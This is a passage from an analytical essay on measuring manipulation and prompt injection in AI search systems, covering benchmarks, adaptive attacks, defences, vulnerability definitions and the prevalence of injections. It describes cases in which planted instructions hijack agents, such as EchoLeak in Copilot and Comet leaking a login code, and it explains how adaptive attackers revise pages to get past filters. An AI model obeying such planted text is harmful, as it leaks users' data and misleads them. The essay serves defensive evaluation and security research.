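DeepSeek never cited the pages that Liu and colleagues planted on the web. It may have filtered them out as unreliable, or it may have searched other sites and never retrieved them. Because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to safeguards, a claim that a product is robust needs as much support as a claim that it is vulnerable.

### 1,000 spam pages and nine AI search systems

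Chen and colleagues report that AI search systems blocked 99.78% of the attacks in their benchmark, SEO-Bench. To build the benchmark, they sent 11,800 keywords to Google, saved the top 50 results for each and used classifiers to find pages that relied on five old spam techniques. These include link farms, which are networks of sites that link to one another to look important, and cloaking, in which a site shows search engines a different page from the one visitors see.

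The researchers kept 200 pages per technique, each paired with the query it had ranked for. They ran the 1,000 queries three times on each of nine systems, for a total of 27,000 requests. They counted an attack as blocked if the system didn't cite the spam page in its answer.

A system could block an attack at any of three steps. In the table below, each percentage covers only the attacks that reached that step. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

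| System | Did not search | Did not retrieve the page | Retrieved but did not cite it | Attacks that succeeded (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75.8% | no separate figure | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini | 16.3% | no separate figure | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Perplexity | 4.6% | 98.2% | 64.7% | 0.6% |
| Komo | 4.2% | 94.9% | 67.3% | 1.6% |
| Open WebUI | 8.1% | 96.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Khoj | 30.9% | 99.6% | 100% | 0% |
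| Storm | 0% | 99.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Perplexica | 0% | 100% | – | 0% |
| GPT Researcher | 1.4% | 95.5% | 100% | 0% |

For Perplexity, the calculation is 0.954 × 0.018 × 0.353 = 0.6%. The 99.78% is also calculated, not a count of blocked requests. Multiplying each step's average across the systems gives 0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 = 0.22% getting through, which leaves 99.78% blocked. This pooled figure is close to the last column's average of 0.27%, but it hides large differences. Attacks succeeded about seven times as often on Komo as the pooled figure suggests. For pages that mix a promotion into copied legitimate text, Komo's rate was 4.5%, or 9 pages out of 200.

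The rates for Perplexity and Komo correspond to 6 and 16 pages out of 1,000. The three runs of each query therefore seem to count as one outcome, giving 1,000 outcomes per system instead of 3,000.

ChatGPT got a perfect score largely because it didn't run a search for 75.8% of the attacks. It refused 30.6% of those queries on safety grounds. According to Chen and colleagues, it mistook the other 69.4% for statements. So about 53% of all the attacks on ChatGPT failed because of a misunderstanding (0.758 × 0.694). A user who typed a full question instead of a keyword might well have triggered a search.

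This accidental protection can also disappear when the company changes the model. The researchers tested the first versions with full search functions, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5. One of the 2026 ChatGPT settings that Jiang and colleagues studied ran nearly 12 searches per answer, though on different queries.

The way the researchers chose the pages also favours the AI search systems. Every page in the benchmark had ranked in Google's top 50 for its query, so Google's failure rate is 100% by construction. Any other search engine would return fewer of these pages, even with no spam filter, because it has a different index and ranking method. To show that the systems filter out spam, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of ordinary pages with similar Google ranks. If the systems left out 97% of those too, most of the "blocking" would be the normal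 difference between search engines' results.

Chen and colleagues sent Google the rewritten queries that AI search systems had generated. Google failed to return the original spam page for 98.16% of them, almost the same as the average rate at which the AI search systems failed to retrieve the pages (98.2%). Rewording alone could therefore account for much of the AI systems' apparent filtering. The paper gives no figure for the original queries sent again, so some of Google's failures may have another cause, such as Google removing pages in the meantime.

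Rewording does much less against an attacker who guesses the new wording, as query stuffing tries to do.

Some of the blocked pages may not have been attacks. When the researchers checked samples by hand, between 77% and 99% of the pages the classifiers had flagged used the technique in question. A harmless page flagged by mistake still counts as a blocked attack if it doesn't appear in an answer.

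A system can also avoid citing spam because it is bad at search. Perplexica had a perfect score, but more than 60% of its links were unreliable, which Chen and colleagues attribute to invented addresses. A system that makes up addresses is unlikely to cite the spam page, or any other particular page. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that an AI agent that gives up early will have a low attack success rate because it does so little. They therefore report how often their defended model completes the user's task, both with and without an attack.

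*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites the SEO-Bench study as evidence that AI search systems filter out old spam but still let through pages written for the generator. The study supports the first claim better than the contrast, because the systems had to find the old spam through ordinary search, whereas the researchers told them to search a particular website for the pages written for the generator.

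### What zero successes allow

ChatGPT did run a search for about 242 of the 1,000 queries, and it cited none of the spam pages. The true success rate in such cases could still be above zero. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attacks fail is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for it gives roughly

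*p* = 3/*n*

The rule uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. The rule works for samples of more than about 30.

The upper limit is 3/242, or 1.2%, for ChatGPT and 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which withstood all 264 attacks in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*. The Wilson interval gives 1.4% for Claude because it leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one. To lower the limit to 0.1%, researchers would need 3,000 independent attacks without a success.

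Treating the 264 trials as independent is again generous. If the six attacks on each question always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 44 independent trials, and the limit would be 6.8%. Half of the 264 trials also used attacks that rarely worked on any of the 13 models, so they were weak tests.

Medical researchers have a similar problem with drugs that appear to have no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining studies of harm, recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. In AI search, an attack can miss its stated goal and still affect the answer. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* also scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most successful attack combined a forged authority with two pages that cited it. In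 15.0% of the cases where this attack failed to win a recommendation, it still moved the answer by at least 0.3. The figure for hidden instructions, which almost never worked, was 2.5%, so ordinary variation between answers probably explains only a small part of the 15.0%.

Even with enough independent trials and thorough scoring, the 3/*n* limit applies only to the kind of attack tested. For example, a thousand failed attacks with a technique from 2010 don't establish an upper limit on the success rate of a technique from 2026.

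### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is text that testers choose in advance, without regard to the system they are testing. An adaptive attacker tries an attack, looks at the result and revises the attack. Most published tests of defences use fixed attacks because they take little effort and are easy to repeat.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Fixed attacks got past it as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist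 injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

The attackers didn't always need to know how the defence worked. One defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different request to see whether the untrusted text is causing its actions. Adaptive attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers knew nothing about this method, and 95% of the time when they had full knowledge of it.

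Fixed tests overstate protection partly because developers can see them. If a company trains its model on a public list of attacks, a good score on that list may show only that the model has learned the list. The attacks also go out of date. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, the older fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no added defence, so even a defence that did nothing would appear to work if tested with that attack on that model.

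Adaptive attackers also get more tries, which raises their success rate even if they learn nothing. Comparisons between fixed and adaptive attacks usually combine the effects of learning and extra tries, which is reasonable if real attackers can practise as often as they like.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varies considerably. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% with Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points with a Llama model. So readers can't correct a fixed-attack result by assuming that the true success rate is 90%.

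A recent Google DeepMind experiment shows how much the attacker's skill and budget can change the result. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, gave models 100 simulated tasks and had a team of 16 AI agents try to make each model take an unrelated action. The agents wrote text for the output of one of the model's tools, saw how the model responded and shared notes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model they tested:

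| Attacking model | Attempts allowed per task | Tasks in which Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash | 150 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 66% |

Applied to the first row alone, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 3% on the success rate. A better attacker succeeded 13% of the time with the same number of attempts, and 34% of the time with about twice as many. The 3% limit was correct for the weaker attackers but did not apply to the stronger one.

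Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, so these aren't success rates for a Google product. They also chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals, so the model couldn't resist simply by recognising that an action was dangerous. In a separate test on 80 other tasks, they left the outside defences on. Their attack succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 tasks within 25 attempts, and an existing open-source attack succeeded in 2.

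Most of this research concerns instructions aimed at agents, but many manipulated pages in AI search contain only false evidence. Repeated revision seems to make these attacks more effective too, since SIREN succeeded far more often within 20 tries than on the first.

On the open web, an attacker gets feedback much more slowly. If each attempt took three days, about the shortest delay Liu and colleagues saw on ChatGPT, 150 attempts in a row would take more than a year. An attacker can avoid most of this delay by giving the product the page's address, revising the page until the attack works, and only then waiting for the product to find it. This doesn't make the product more likely to find the page, so I expect adaptive attackers to improve a page's effect on the model faster than they improve its chances of retrieval.

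### SearchInject: a defence tested on fixed pages

*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of its defence more clearly than most papers that propose one. The defence is a filter between the retriever and the generator. It scores each page on relevance to the query, signs of spam and resemblance to an instruction, then withholds pages with a high combined score.

The researchers tested the filter with 300 queries about scientific claims and four kinds of manipulated page per query. With a word-matching retriever, the manipulated page entered the top ten in 1,129 of 1,200 cases without the filter and in 190 with it. The filter reduced these cases by 83% to 84% on all three retrievers tested. It also withheld about 0.6% of ordinary results, above the researchers' target of 0.5%.

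This is a large reduction with little downside, but it applies to pages the researchers had fixed beforehand. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no attack designed to evade the filter, and that all four kinds of page had already appeared during development. Only the queries and the types of planted instruction were new.

Their results also suggest where an adaptive attacker might start. On one retriever, 15.1% of manipulated pages still got through on average, but the figure was 50.0% for pages whose instruction resembled an ordinary question about sentiment. An attacker could find that type of instruction with a few trials and no optimisation, and then get pages through at more than three times the average rate.

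The researchers then checked whether less exposure led to fewer successful attacks. They selected 104 cases in which the manipulated page reached the generator with the filter off, and gave the retrieved text to two small models. The filter removed the page in 83 of these cases. But even without the filter, neither model clearly carried out the planted instruction in any of them, though four cases remained unresolved. Because the filter had no confirmed successes to prevent, Zhou and colleagues say they can't estimate a reduction in attack success. If they had reported only the results with the filter, "no confirmed hijacks in 104 attacks" would have looked like strong evidence for the defence.

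Li and colleagues built a defence against pages rewritten to attract citations. It combines a retrained reranker with written guidance for the generator, and it reduced the average attack success rate from 50.32% to 6.20% across seven rewriting methods and five models. The generator still used 94.12% of the harmless evidence. The defence also worked against methods that the researchers had left out when building it, which is better evidence than success against familiar ones. But those methods weren't necessarily adapted to the defence, so this result doesn't show what would happen if a seller revised its page after each failure.

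### Why resistance to cheap attacks still matters

It would be unfair to demand proof that no attack can ever succeed. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, because a successful attack may always come later. Nasr and colleagues accept this too, and say that the most an evaluation can do is try hard to break a defence and "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

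Herley also warns against the opposite mistake of letting no test result count in a product's favour, which would make the claim that it is insecure impossible to refute. For example, "Somebody will eventually manipulate this product" can't be proved false because it has no deadline. He adds that possible attacks don't always happen. By 2016 he had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

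Attackers also have limited budgets. Nasr and colleagues gave theirs a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much it would cost to break. Someone promoting thousands of products needs a method cheap enough to repeat. Nasr and colleagues also found that detectors can still block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A filter that stops these may spare users most of the manipulation they would otherwise meet, even if an expert could quickly get past it.

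Some defences also survive adaptive tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from models over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code, which checked the model's output, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at 0.02%, but the rule assumes independent attacks, and this attacker built on its earlier attempts.

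This defence is hard to apply to AI search. A program can check an answer for a known password, but it can't detect whether a coffee machine recommendation came from an honest review or a planted one.

A failed attack is therefore more useful for answering some questions than others. The pages in SEO-Bench are real spam that had succeeded on Google, which makes them a better guide to low-effort attacks than anything invented in a laboratory. The results suggest that these nine systems would seldom have cited old Google spam pages if spammers had reused them. But the benchmark has 200 pages for each technique, however common that technique is on the web, so 99.78% isn't the share of all such spam that the systems keep out. Spammers whose old pages stop working also have a reason to write new ones for AI search.

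## When a manipulation effect counts as a vulnerability

Researchers often call it a vulnerability when a web page changes an AI search system's answer. The company may reply that its product worked as designed and summarised a bad page. Both sides can accept the same success rate and still disagree, because the rate doesn't determine whether the effect is a vulnerability. The label matters because a vulnerability can earn its finder a reward and get a public identifier that other companies track, while a bad answer usually goes to a feedback form.

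### Three definitions

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the best-known public catalogue of security flaws. Each flaw gets an identifier so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Organisations known as numbering authorities assign the identifiers, and many of these authorities are the companies that make the affected products.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Behaviour with no security impact should not count.

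Whether a manipulation effect in AI search counts as a vulnerability therefore depends largely on the product's policy. A product that summarises web pages has to let those pages influence its answers, so influence alone doesn't break any policy. But if the company has stated that its model treats pages as information and never as instructions, the model breaks that policy when it follows a page's instructions. Without such a statement, the numbering authority has to judge what policy the product implies.

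The rules set no minimum success rate. An authority needs "reasonable evidence" that the vulnerability exists, so an attack that works once in fifty attempts could qualify. An authority that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier anyway. It may not base its decision solely on the product's use of AI.

Some of the rules would exclude results from the experiments in earlier sections. Each record must name at least one affected product, and flaws in products that were never publicly available should not get identifiers. A weakness in the shopping pipeline that Yin and colleagues built would therefore probably not qualify, although one in the public model inside it might. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detector doesn't normally count either. A spammer who rewords a page until it gets past a filter hasn't found a vulnerability unless, for example,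 the filter is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw.

The company that makes the product usually gets the first chance to assign a CVE identifier, but it has no veto. If it declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours of being asked about a publicly disclosed issue, an organisation higher up in the CVE Program must decide whether a vulnerability exists.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, uses a much broader definition. The new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, released in August, ranks prompt injection first (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection happens when input changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The input can come from a retrieved page and need not be visible or readable to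 people, according to a guide to the list by Respan (2026), which sells AI testing tools. By this definition, text on a page that gets a model to write its summary in German is a prompt injection, even if nobody is worse off.

The US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in 2025 (AI 100-2e2025). As Qian and colleagues note, it distinguishes the mechanism of an attack from its impact. Indirect prompt injection is a mechanism that can cause a false answer, a leak of private data or a system failure, but a false answer can also result from planted evidence. The taxonomy helps people describe an attack, but it doesn't set a threshold for calling a finding a vulnerability.

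| Does the definition require... | CVE rules | NIST taxonomy | OWASP's prompt injection entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| a named product? | Yes | No | No |
| a broken security policy? | Yes, or damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability | No | No, unintended behaviour is enough |
| a reproduction rate? | No, only reasonable evidence | No | No |
| harm? | A possible security impact, but no actual victim | No, it classifies impacts | No |

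These documents don't really contradict each other because they have different purposes. OWASP wants developers to consider a type of risk, while a numbering authority has to judge one flaw in one product. A researcher can therefore correctly say that a page carried out a prompt injection "as OWASP defines it" without having shown that the product has a vulnerability in the CVE sense.

### What companies reward

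Companies that run bug bounties, which pay for reports of flaws, set narrower conditions. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Researchers may target only their own test accounts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

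Manipulated search answers are not on the list. A researcher could submit one under a clause for other flaws, which OpenAI considers case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have specific fixes. A page that moves a coffee machine from third place to first would be unlikely to meet either condition. The winning edits in the SIREN experiment worked in 80.5% of replays on average, so as a group they would have passed a 50% threshold, but they would have fallen outside the main category because they changed a recommendation instead of an agent's actions.

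The 50% rule makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. If a million agents read a page with an injection that works one time in ten, it would hijack about 100,000 of them and still fail the test. An injection that works every time would pass even if no product ever retrieved the page it was on.

The announcement also doesn't specify a number of attempts. An attack with a true success rate of 30% has about a 22% chance of working at least twice in three attempts, which would look like a pass, but only about a 5% chance of working at least 10 times in 20.

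Google made a similar distinction when it opened a separate bounty for AI flaws in October 2025. It offered rewards for attacks that make a product take harmful actions or leak private data. It asked people to report bad content through the product's feedback tools instead, because fixing such content takes long-term work on the model and doesn't suit a programme that pays for individual flaws.

### An accepted report and a declined one

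EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed a prompt injection that clearly counts as a vulnerability. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions for the model. When the victim later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with the victim's own files. The instructions made Copilot put confidential text into a web address, which the victim's software loaded without the victim clicking on anything, sending the text to the attacker.

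Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711, rated it critical and fixed it on its own servers. It said no customers had been affected. The two sides had little to argue about, since the flaw let an outsider read data they had no right to see. It qualified as a vulnerability even without known victims, because the CVE rules require only a possible impact.

A few months later, Google declined a report from the security firm FireTail showing that Gemini read instructions written in special characters that people can't see on the screen. An attacker could hide such text in a calendar invitation or a product review. In one of FireTail's examples, a phone review contained invisible text pointing to a scam shop. Google replied that this was social engineering, not a security bug, because an attacker could exploit it only by deceiving the user. FireTail objected that users can't protect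 themselves against text they can't see, and that some rival products already removed the characters.

I find FireTail's argument stronger on this point. Social engineering normally means tricking a person, but here the hidden text acts on the model first. Google's position is easier to defend if the only result is a misleading sentence that the user can check.

Companies can also misapply their own rules. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that planted instructions could make Anthropic's Claude send a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic first rejected the report as a model safety issue outside the programme's scope. A few days later, it said that this kind of data theft was in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake. A rejection, like a successful test, is therefore weak evidence of whether a finding is a vulnerability.

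### Four hard cases

If an AI search system recommends a shop's coffee machine over a similar one because its page is clearer, that isn't a vulnerability by any of the three definitions, because the developer wanted the model to use clear information and the shop didn't break a policy.

The case is harder when the writing lifts a worse product above better ones. If polished prose puts a $199 machine at the top of a list of affordable ones, this is ranking manipulation under Qian and colleagues' scheme, even though every sentence on the page is true. I would call this a quality problem, because the system has a defect in how it ranks products but the attacker has gained no access to anything.

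Thomas Germain's article about hot-dog-eating journalists made a false claim that no other source contradicted. The article contained no instructions, but ChatGPT and Google repeated the claim. Qian and colleagues would classify this as evidence poisoning. In OWASP's list, it fits better under misinformation than under prompt injection. Respan describes misinformation as credible but wrong output that influences a decision.

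It is hard to say what a company should fix here. A system that refused to repeat any claim with only one source would be useless for questions about small restaurants and new companies. It is fair to criticize the product for not telling the user that the claim comes from a single personal website, but the model did what its developers intended when it reported what it found.

**Hidden text that changes a recommendation** is a prompt injection by OWASP's definition if the text is an instruction and the model follows it. The CVE rules are more open to interpretation. One numbering authority might find an implicit promise that the product won't follow instructions from web pages, while another might see no security impact in a different camera recommendation.

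A manipulation effect counts as a vulnerability only if the hidden text caused the change in the answer, which can be shown only by comparison with an otherwise identical version containing neutral text. The content of the hidden text also matters. Hidden product facts might change the answer in much the same way as visible ones would, so hiding them deceives human readers but doesn't show that the model treats information as instructions.

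In August 2025, the browser company Brave described how a web page could make Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, leak a user's data. An instruction hidden in a Reddit comment took effect when the user asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet then looked up the user's email address, read a login code in the user's inbox and posted both as a reply on Reddit. Perplexity worked on fixes, although Brave found the first one incomplete.

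This flaw is a vulnerability under the CVE rules because it breaches confidentiality. It also fits OWASP's definition and is the kind of agent hijacking that OpenAI rewards people for reporting. Brave makes a competing browser, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't change how to classify the flaw.

### Spam or security failure

People who regard the first three cases as spam or quality problems can point to the history of web search. Publishers have always tried to influence rankings, and search engines have responded by demoting pages instead of announcing a vulnerability each time an attempt succeeded. Google's spam policies prohibit hidden text meant to manipulate search engines and now also cover attempts to manipulate its AI responses. A site that breaks these policies may rank lower or disappear from the results.

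This approach suits manipulation that has no sharp boundary. A company can keep adjusting its ranking and penalise the worst offenders, even though it can't release a patch that separates persuasive writing from excessively persuasive writing. The approach also avoids flooding the CVE catalogue with records for individual bad answers.

The opposing view is that AI search has changed what a successful manipulation does, because someone who reads a finished answer may not notice that a single page determined it. A bad recommendation can also lead directly to a security problem. When researchers planted pages about an add-on that didn't exist, GPT-5.4 mini gave users the command to install it. If an attacker had published malicious software under that name, users who ran the command would have installed it.

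Hidden instructions are also a concern because the model follows a stranger's text as if it were a command. The same weakness that lets an attacker change a camera recommendation could expose emails if the company connects the model to an inbox. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises developers to assume that such instructions will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go.

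The same manipulation can be both spam and a security failure. Google's spam policy covers the publisher's conduct, while a vulnerability is a property of the product. A page with hidden instructions can break the spam policy and also show that the model follows instructions it finds in web pages. Removing the page from Google's results deals with that publisher but leaves the model unchanged, and a product that uses another search index may still find the page.

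If an AI search system obeys an instruction planted in a source, I would therefore treat that as a security weakness, with low severity if the result is trivial. Repeating a false claim that has no competing source is usually a quality problem, but it may do more harm. For example, a system that repeats a fake cure for coeliac disease could badly hurt someone without breaching any security policy. Calling an effect a vulnerability doesn't tell readers how much damage it can do, so the damage needs its own description.

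### How common planted instructions are

A technique can work without many people using it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for instructions to AI models on the public web. They scanned 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials, news articles and similar pages.

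The researchers confirmed 15,387 injections, of which 12,075 came from Common Crawl. They found the other 3,312 by searching for suspicious phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, so it would be wrong to divide the total by 1.2 billion. The Common Crawl injections were on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million, and 285 hosts, about 11 per million.

Most of the injections had little to do with search rankings:

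| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, for example with requests for random output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improving the reputation of a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because an injection can have several purposes. Many site owners seem to be defending themselves against companies that collect their content, so counting every injection as an attack on users would be misleading.

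About one injection in ten (1,521) aimed at reputation, the purpose closest to the manipulation of AI search. These included 1,040 that promoted content or products and 502 that demanded positive reviews. Over a third of the 1,521 (541) came from one host and used a single template telling models to treat that host's pages as the authoritative source. The number of hosts is therefore a better guide than the number of injections to how many people use the technique.

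The scan gives a lower limit on how common explicit instructions in text are. It would miss unusual wording, most other languages, instructions inside images and pages that show their instructions only to AI agents. It also wasn't designed to find planted evidence, so it would probably have missed the 13 posts that Liu and colleagues bought for $14 unless they also contained one of the phrases it searched for. This is a large gap, because false evidence worked much better than hidden instructions in the comparison of 13 models described earlier.

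The injections also tend to stay online. Khodayari and colleagues found archived copies of some pages from a year earlier, and 65.8% of those copies already contained an injection. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. That probably reduces exposure, since AI search systems may retrieve popular sites more often, but the study didn't measure retrieval.

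### Whether models follow them

In a separate experiment, Khodayari and colleagues tested how models respond to these pages. They chose 100 different injections at random and took one page for each. They gave every page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. They counted an injection as successful if the model followed it instead of the request for a summary.

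This happened in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for the two closed models, where 5 of 800 trials succeeded. The format made a considerable difference:

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text of the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's visible structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
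| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues suggest that plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, so the model takes it for ordinary content. Some of the difference comes from errors, because a model can't follow instructions on a page that is too long for it to process. Excluding trials with errors raises the overall rate only slightly, from 1.6% to 1.8%.

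Extracting only the text of each page may also have removed some injections. About half of the injections in the collection were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends before the page itself, and text extraction would leave these out. If the sample contained such injections, the 3.9% success rate includes trials in which the injection never reached the model, and the rate among the other trials would be higher.

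In six trials, the model recognised that an instruction had been injected and still followed it. The closed models flagged an injection in about a quarter of their trials, compared with 5% for small models.

These percentages don't give the success rate of a typical injection on the web, because the researchers sampled different wordings, so a prompt on one page was as likely to be selected as one on a thousand pages. The percentages also don't apply directly to AI search, where a model answers from several pages and may never retrieve the one with the injection. Multiplying 15,387 by 1.6% wouldn't give the number of successful attacks either, because the same page might affect nobody or thousands of people, depending on how many agents read it.

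### Harm to users

No published study appears to have measured how many people an AI search system has harmed by repeating or obeying a manipulated page. The experiments measure changes in answers, and the scan by Khodayari and colleagues counts injections. To measure harm, researchers would also need to know how many users saw the changed answers, what they did next and what they would have done otherwise.

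Incident databases come closest, but they are hard to interpret. According to Respan, OWASP's team collected 7,714 incidents for the 2026 list from public databases of vulnerabilities and AI harms, and sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. The incident record counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a practitioner vote counted for the rest. Prompt injection ranked first overall but would not have made the top ten on incident count alone.

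OWASP attributes the small number of successful prompt injection attacks in public databases to the effort companies put into stopping them. That may be true, but the count would also be low if few attackers tried or few succeeded. Attacks may also go unnoticed. Someone who buys a poor coffee machine on an assistant's advice has no reason to suspect a hidden instruction, so they are unlikely to report it.

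Misinformation showed the opposite difference, ranking near the bottom of the list in the practitioners' vote but near the top in the incident record. This suggests that wrong answers from AI systems do cause reported problems. But the category includes mistakes that models make without outside interference, so its ranking doesn't show how many of those problems began with a manipulated page.

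## What evidence should precede a report

Researchers who get an AI search system to repeat a planted claim must decide what to tell the company and the public, usually without knowing how many users the weakness affects. No standards body appears to have set an evidence threshold for such reports. But security researchers have long debated what an experiment must show to support a claim about a real system, and much of their advice applies here.

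### Advice from security research

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists ten common mistakes in studies that use machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware. All 30 papers examined, drawn from the field's four leading conferences, contained at least three of the mistakes. More than half relied at least partly on lab-only evaluation, which means testing a system only in the laboratory without discussing its practical limitations. More than half had problems with the threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

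One of their own experiments shows how a laboratory sample can inflate a result. A well-known method for detecting malicious Android apps found 96.4% of them when the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores, partly because it had learned to recognise the store. When every app came from Google Play, it found 84.6%. Similarly, a manipulated page that competes with nine short product listings may owe some of its success to how the researchers chose those listings.

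Arp and colleagues don't object to laboratory experiments as such. If researchers had narrowed their claims to fit a limitation, the reviewers counted the mistake as absent. By this standard, researchers can publish a fixed-context test without a live-web test if they claim only how a model responds to a page it receives. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading their list before designing an experiment.

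*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives advice on testing defences against inputs designed to fool a model. It recommends starting every evaluation with an explicit threat model, because otherwise nobody can say what result would refute the claim. If the attacker is a coffee-machine seller, its goal might be first place in answers about affordable machines. The seller can see the answers but not the ranking scores, and can edit its own page. It can't put that page into the model's input, so researchers who do this in a fixed-context test should say that they did this step for the attacker.

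Carlini and colleagues also require attacks to stay within the conditions under which a defence is supposed to work. If a company promised only that its product ignores instructions on web pages, a false price planted on a page would be worth reporting but wouldn't break that promise.

Some checks help interpret failed attacks. An attacker who gets more attempts should succeed more often, and a new attack should work on a target already known to be weak. Someone who reports that a product resisted a page should therefore show that the same page works on another model and that the product fetched it.

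The nearest official guidance comes from the US standards agency NIST and covers agents rather than search answers. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post by staff at NIST's CAISI centre, describes tests of whether planted text can make an agent take harmful actions. According to Weights & Biases, which sells tools for AI developers, CAISI found that repeating attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. NIST has also released test code, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, for other researchers to run. But the method is not settled, since MeriTalk reports that CAISI has asked companies how they measure the security of their agents.

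Newer US documents don't fill the gap. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft that NIST released in November, offers shared terms for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, but leaves testing practice to future guides. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. That definition would exclude an agent that obeyed a page an attacker had planted.

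### A paired protocol

Qian and colleagues have proposed the most detailed design for this kind of test. They wrote it for llms.txt, but it would work for an ordinary web page with few changes.

The design varies the file and how the system treats it. The file is absent, benign or adversarial. The system ignores it, reads the whole text, takes only the links, or applies a fuller set of safeguards. Everything else stays the same, including the site, the search index, the model version, the number of results retrieved and the attacker's budget. Each trial starts in a fresh session, and the researchers randomise the order of the conditions within groups of related queries about the same site.

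For each trial, the security loss is 1 if the attacker achieves any of the prohibited effects and 0 otherwise. The effect of moving from condition *z*₀ to condition *z*₁ is the average difference in loss:

Δ(*z*₁, *z*₀) = E[*L*(*z*₁) − *L*(*z*₀)]

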